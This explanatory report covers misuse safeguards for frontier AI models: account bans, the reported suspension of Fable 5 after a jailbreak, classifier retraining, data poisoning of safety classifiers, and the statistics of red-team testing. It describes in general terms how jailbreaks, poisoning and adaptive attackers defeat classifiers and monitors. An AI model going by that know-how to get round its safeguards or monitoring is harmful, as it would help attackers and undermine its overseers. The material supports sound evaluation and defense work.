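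One remedy is to let holds expire. If nobody has reviewed an account within, say, four hours, the developer could restore it but send its requests on the suspicious subject to a weaker model. The hold should also be as narrow as possible. Suspending a company's API account cuts off all its customers, and an attacker could send harmful requests through the company's product to trigger this. If the company labels its customers, the developer can suspend only the one responsible.

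Redwood would permanently ban people whom reviewers catch working on a biological weapon and report them to the FBI. It would also consider suing them and temporarily banning their close associates. Banning associates makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrongful ban could cut off a virologist's whole laboratory. A report to the FBI is even harder to undo, since the developer can't call off an investigation. But it may be the only way to stop someone from using answers they have already saved.

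### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later because a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order followed a reported failure of Fable 5's misuse safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

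Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A script Willison (2026) was running got an answer at 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error a minute later. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. With better identity checks, Anthropic might have been able to exclude only the people covered by the order.

The suspension may have prevented little misuse. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it says government testers also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

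Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only its "safety margin", the many probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. To make such judgments less arbitrary, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

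The Amazon bypass would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. A developer has an interest in low scores, so it helps that Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but outside testers would still need to apply it.

### Turning one attack into better safeguards

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

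This kind of repair originated in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers learn quickly from each jailbreak they find instead of trying to build a perfect defence. The paper tested five defences, giving each a few successful examples of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar attacks of each kind, and the defences learned from these too.

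The best method retrained the classifier that reads requests. After a single example of each kind of attack, the success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The average success rate was about 1.3% with the generated attacks and about 12% without them.

Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, so their test didn't include an attacker who studied the retrained classifier and tried again. They also assumed the developer would discover successful jailbreaks after the answers had gone out. If discovery takes too long, or if one answer is enough to do serious harm, a quick repair doesn't help much.

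A simple calculation shows how quick it has to be. Suppose an expert needs six hours to develop a jailbreak, as the UK AI Security Institute's experts did with GPT-5.5, and starts on a new one as soon as the developer blocks the last. He has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

repair time / (repair time + 6 hours)

If an attacker needs six hours to find a new jailbreak and the developer takes two weeks to find and block each one, the attacker has a working jailbreak about 98% of the time. That share falls to 50% if the developer takes six hours, and to about 14% if it takes one. Better classifiers also help because they lengthen the time an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak.

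Anthropic now takes reports of Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne and is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also promised to share significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse with the US government, along with the new safeguards, so that officials can test them. Threat-intelligence specialists, who study how attackers operate, work on the same team as the engineers who build Anthropic's safeguards.

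Redwood suggests that a developer can also use a reported jailbreak to search recent traffic for similar requests and find people who used the technique before anyone reported it. How far back it can search depends on how long it keeps the traffic.

### Poisoned training data

Training a classifier on attackers' messages also gives attackers some control over what it learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker who corrupted 1% of the training data could make a retrained classifier refuse up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. They urge developers to harden such systems before deployment.

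Adding clean data may not dilute the effect of poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The experiments mostly concerned the initial training of language models, so we can infer little about safety classifiers from the number itself.

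A developer who checks only the average refusal rate could easily overlook a poisoned classifier. If the classifier refuses every question on a subject that makes up 0.01% of traffic, total refusals rise only from 0.05% to 0.06%. The developer therefore needs to test each new version on many separate subjects, as well as on old attacks. The developer can also limit how many training examples come from one account, and Redwood proposes that a person approve each update. These steps slow the repair, so for a serious jailbreak the developer may want to temporarily block that one technique while it tests the retrained classifier.

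### Appeals, privacy and legitimate researchers

In April 2026, a security researcher asked Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude Code refused and pointed the researcher to the Cyber Verification Program. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that other researchers couldn't continue a conversation once something in it had triggered the block. Even a simple follow-up failed, and they had to start again.

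The developer needs to judge messages together to catch tasks split into harmless parts, but this means a mistaken flag can keep counting against the user. A successful appeal should therefore also clear the earlier flag.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept complaints about wrongful blocks. Anthropic gives participants in its cyber programme a form and says its staff review the specific block. OpenAI asks approved users for the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide appeals against suspensions and bans, within a stated time.

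Appeals are a poor measure of how often safeguards refuse people by mistake, because most of those people don't appeal. If a system wrongly refuses 500 people and 25 of them appeal, even a fair appeals process will find at most 25 of the mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would give a much better estimate. Attackers will also appeal, partly to find out what gave them away. Asking for proof of identity discourages them, but it also discourages honest users who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

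Reviewers can't judge an appeal without a record of what the user wrote. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts".

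With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced an alternative that lets businesses keep the records in cloud storage they control. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without any retention. Customer review should work reasonably well when the attacker is a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. It is much weaker when the whole company is a front, because the attackers would be reviewing their own requests.

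## How can a developer show that such a defence is good enough?

A developer with classifiers, account reviews and a quick way to repair both still has to decide whether these safeguards protect well enough to release the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the policy research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge this. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the available safeguards but does not recommend any combination of them, because measuring how well they resist new attacks is still a research problem.

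### Testing the whole stack

A developer has to test the layers together, because they interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack let through more harmful questions than separate tests of its layers had suggested. The choice of attack matters even more. McKenzie and colleagues' best stack stopped every standard attack on the most dangerous questions, but it didn't stop an attack designed for layered defences. A useful test therefore needs attackers who know how the defence is designed.

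The developer also needs to state which harm the defence should prevent. A specific claim, such as "a novice can't get enough help to produce a dangerous pathogen", determines much of the test's design, while "the model is safe" is impossible to test. Testers need to make requests that cover the whole project and get answers that a novice could use. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), most red-teaming ends as soon as harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. That comparison is needed to know how much the model added.

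Testers should attack the version that the developer will release, with the same access a real attacker would have. GovAI recommends assessing each major deployment separately, since a model can have different safeguards on different platforms and for vetted users. It also finds that current evaluations mostly cover the model itself and leave out parts of the stack such as access controls and monitoring after release. The test should also include bans, because a tester who can trigger the classifiers 170 times and keep his account is attacking an easier target than the live service.

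### The UK's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, places such tests in a five-step procedure:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.
2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep him out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
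3. It collects evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather this evidence or check it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and ideally lets third parties criticise its reasoning.

In the stack described here, a classifier is a system safeguard, a passport check is an access safeguard and retraining after an attack is a maintenance safeguard. The developer chooses its own requirements in the first step of the procedure, so a company could follow all five steps and show only that it had met a very low standard. Outside critics should therefore examine the requirements before the test results.

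### A safety case

A developer can write the justification in the fifth step as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer can argue that the system is safe because the model can't do the dangerous task at all, but once the model can do it, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

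*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The argument's main claim is that the guarded model's expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year, stays below a threshold T. The attackers it considers are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A project counts as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

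Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests and hide it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get as many answers as they can. They may take the requests in any order and use anything a novice could find or buy, including black-market jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards.

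The testers' motives affect this curve. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay testers for successful attacks and drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. They also want it to avoid hiring anyone who owns shares in the company, because a shareholder would lose money if their own attack delayed a release.

In this design, if testers do something that would get them banned during the main test, they keep their accounts and the developer adds time to their scores. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try. Clymer and colleagues separate the two tests because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results erratic. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the work,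 also calls testing everything at once "often practically challenging".

Adding hours is better than ignoring bans, but it treats a ban only as a delay. Someone who has shown his passport might give up after the first ban, and someone who works out what gave him away might do better on his next account. A smaller test with real bans would show whether the added hours are about right.

### From hours of effort to extra risk

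Clymer and colleagues then convert the testers' hours into risk with an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm that people can do because the AI system is available. The central equation shifts the novice's progress by the time he loses to the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests he has made, Q is the number he would make per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the time he needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. p_pre and p_post give his chance of success after a given time with the unguarded and the guarded model, respectively. Suppose his project takes 100 requests at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. He then needs 90 days to reach the chance of success he would have had after 50 days with the unguarded model.

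Many people give up before then, so the yearly risk also depends on how long they persist:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI assistant.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Five novices start each year, and each one who finishes has a 2% chance of success:

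| Situation | Days to finish | Share of novices who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Guarded assistant | 90 | 8% | 0.008 |
| Unguarded assistant | 50 | 30% | 0.030 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.029 successes a year, or about one every 34 years. The guarded one adds 0.007, or about one every 143 years, so the safeguards remove roughly three-quarters of the added risk. If a success killed 1,000 people on average, the guarded assistant would add seven expected deaths a year. The developer would compare that number with its threshold.

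### Which assumptions carry the result?

Only the 40 days in that example came from the red team. The other numbers come from expert judgment and tests of what the unguarded model can do. If 20% of novices instead of 8% lasted 90 days, the guarded assistant would add 0.019 successes a year, nearly three times as many, with the same safeguards. There is very little evidence on how long would-be attackers persist, so I expect experts to disagree more about this figure than about the red-team results.

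Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative":

- No novice succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes.
- A novice sends a guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as he would send an unguarded one.
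- He needs a fixed number of answers per day and gains little from more.

An adaptive attacker can undermine the last two. He can skip the best-guarded requests and look for those answers elsewhere, and once he has a universal jailbreak he can collect and store months' worth of answers in an afternoon. If he posts the jailbreak online, E(r) falls for everyone at once.

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden loss of all safeguards to account for a jailbreak being shared. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still need a long time to complete their projects. The hypothetical developer commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, well before the risk would cross the threshold. Both figures are illustrative, and the argument works only for slow projects. A month is far too long if an attacker can do the damage within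 days, as in much cybercrime, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

### What 300 failed attempts can show

Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 1%

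If the true success rate were above 1%, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives the approximate upper bound on the success rate, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even the 1% bound offers limited comfort if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

Red-team attempts aren't independent, though. If ten testers each try 30 variations on a single idea of their own, and all variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the test covers ten ideas instead of 300. The upper bound on the share of such ideas that work then rises from 1% to about 26%.

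Learning causes a different problem, because p changes between attempts. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 on his first attempt, 2 in 100,000 on his second, and so on. A test of 300 attempts would find no successful attack about 64% of the time, yet he has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000 attempts. A tester who assumed a constant p that gave the same 64% for 300 attempts would have predicted a 78% chance.

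Choosing attacks at random avoids both problems but narrows the conclusion. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI assembled at random from more than 60 published techniques. None was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that at most about 0.3% of such random combinations are. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the test left out attacks that someone revises after each refusal, so the bound does not apply to them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is compatible with FAR.AI's result.

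For adaptive attacks, counting attackers makes more sense than counting attempts. If 20 testers work separately for 40 hours each and all fail, the upper bound is about 14%, so up to one in seven equally skilled people might still succeed in that time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 testers and 12,000 hours.

### Fifty requests without getting caught

Redwood Research proposes testing whether the developer catches the attacker, rather than whether it blocks every answer. A red team of experts in biology and language models tries to get answers to about 50 varied requests for help with a biological weapon. The service passes if the team can't do this without a very high chance of getting caught. The team knows the main countermeasures, though not necessarily the unpublished details, and may rehearse on a copy they build from open models. Redwood would repeat the test with several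 teams.

If detections are independent, monitors with a 5% detection rate per request, as assumed earlier, would catch a team about 92% of the time over 50 requests. Raising that to 99% would require a detection rate of about 9% per request.

Tests with a few teams can't establish such a high figure alone. If the monitors catch all five teams, the true chance of escape could still be as high as 45%. The developer should therefore also report how often and how early the monitors flagged each team. Twelve flags on a team, the first on its third request, are much more reassuring than one flag on its 49th. A flag should count as a catch only if it leads to a suspension or ban before the team has what it needs.

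### Does a time limit make safeguards look better than they are?

Human red-teaming with a fixed budget of hours has several advantages. Testers change their approach when it fails, the results arrive before release, and the developer can compare the hours with those for an earlier system. The testers are also usually more skilled than the novices a safety case is about.

The objection is that the test stops when the money runs out, while attackers can continue. In Anthropic's week-long public challenge, nobody got the model to answer every question until the last two days, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete success. After release, more people search for weaknesses, and they can share what they find. They can also automate the search, as the AI Security Institute has done.

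The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a pass as proof of security, but a weaker argument against the tests themselves. Developers can still learn from a failure what to fix, and a test without bans can make the safeguards look worse than they are. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release, perhaps through a bug bounty, and give it months to search for weaknesses. The developer could then keep updating its estimate instead of relying on a single result that becomes outdated.

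### Measures to report together

No single number can describe a layered defence, and five are worth reporting together:

| Measure | What it shows | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to find a universal jailbreak | How hard the first success is | Anyone who copies a published jailbreak needs far less effort |
| Quality of the answers obtained | Whether the help is any use | A low average can hide a few excellent answers |
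| Chance of detection before the project is complete | Whether the developer can still intervene | It depends on the number of requests and accounts |
| False positive rate | What the safeguards cost harmless users | A developer can lower it by catching fewer attacks |
| Time to repair | How long a known jailbreak keeps working | A repair can't take back earlier answers |

A developer needs to measure answer quality again for each serious jailbreak, because the loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured may not recur. PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models* lists a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues with the opposite result in its title, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

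### What developers and evaluators disclose

Outside evaluators now publish some of these measures. SecureBio asks developers for one version of each model as close as possible to the planned product, and another without safety filters or safety training. The second version shows what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. SecureBio has released its own reports on some models, including GPT-5.5, and its figures for GPT-6 Astra cover both wrongly refused requests and harmful ones that got through.

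Its access still depends on the developers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* says that companies often set the scope of outside tests and that no rule requires them to act on the findings. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen without a settled process. Officials raised doubts about its safeguards in informal talks, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. An agreed test with a pass mark would have given both sides a better basis for that decision.

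Developers disclose a fair amount about the design of their safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes how its classifiers work together, and OpenAI has published refusal rates on jailbreak tests. A reader can't learn from either how many hours an expert would need to get past the safeguards, or how likely OpenAI would be to notice the expert. Anthropic has published attempts, vulnerabilities and refusal rates for its classifiers in research papers, but not the score at which the classifiers refuse.

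Reporting standards are more developed for dangerous capabilities than for safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write STREAM, a standard for how model reports should describe capability tests, starting with chemistry and biology. For safeguards, FAR.AI has published a minimum standard listing known attacks that a model should withstand. Better reporting may soon matter legally too, because new legislation increasingly relies on the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

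Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that a report on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and it proposes three tiers of disclosure to balance this risk against the benefits of openness. The AI Security Institute accepts that some safeguard details are commercially sensitive and suggests that developers publish redacted versions of their justifications.

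These concerns apply to working jailbreaks, harmful answers and exact thresholds, but hardly to the number of testers, the hours they worked, whether the developer enforced bans, or the share of harmless requests it refused. Those details would give an attacker little help, and without them a reader can't tell whether "no universal jailbreak found" followed a week of work or a year.
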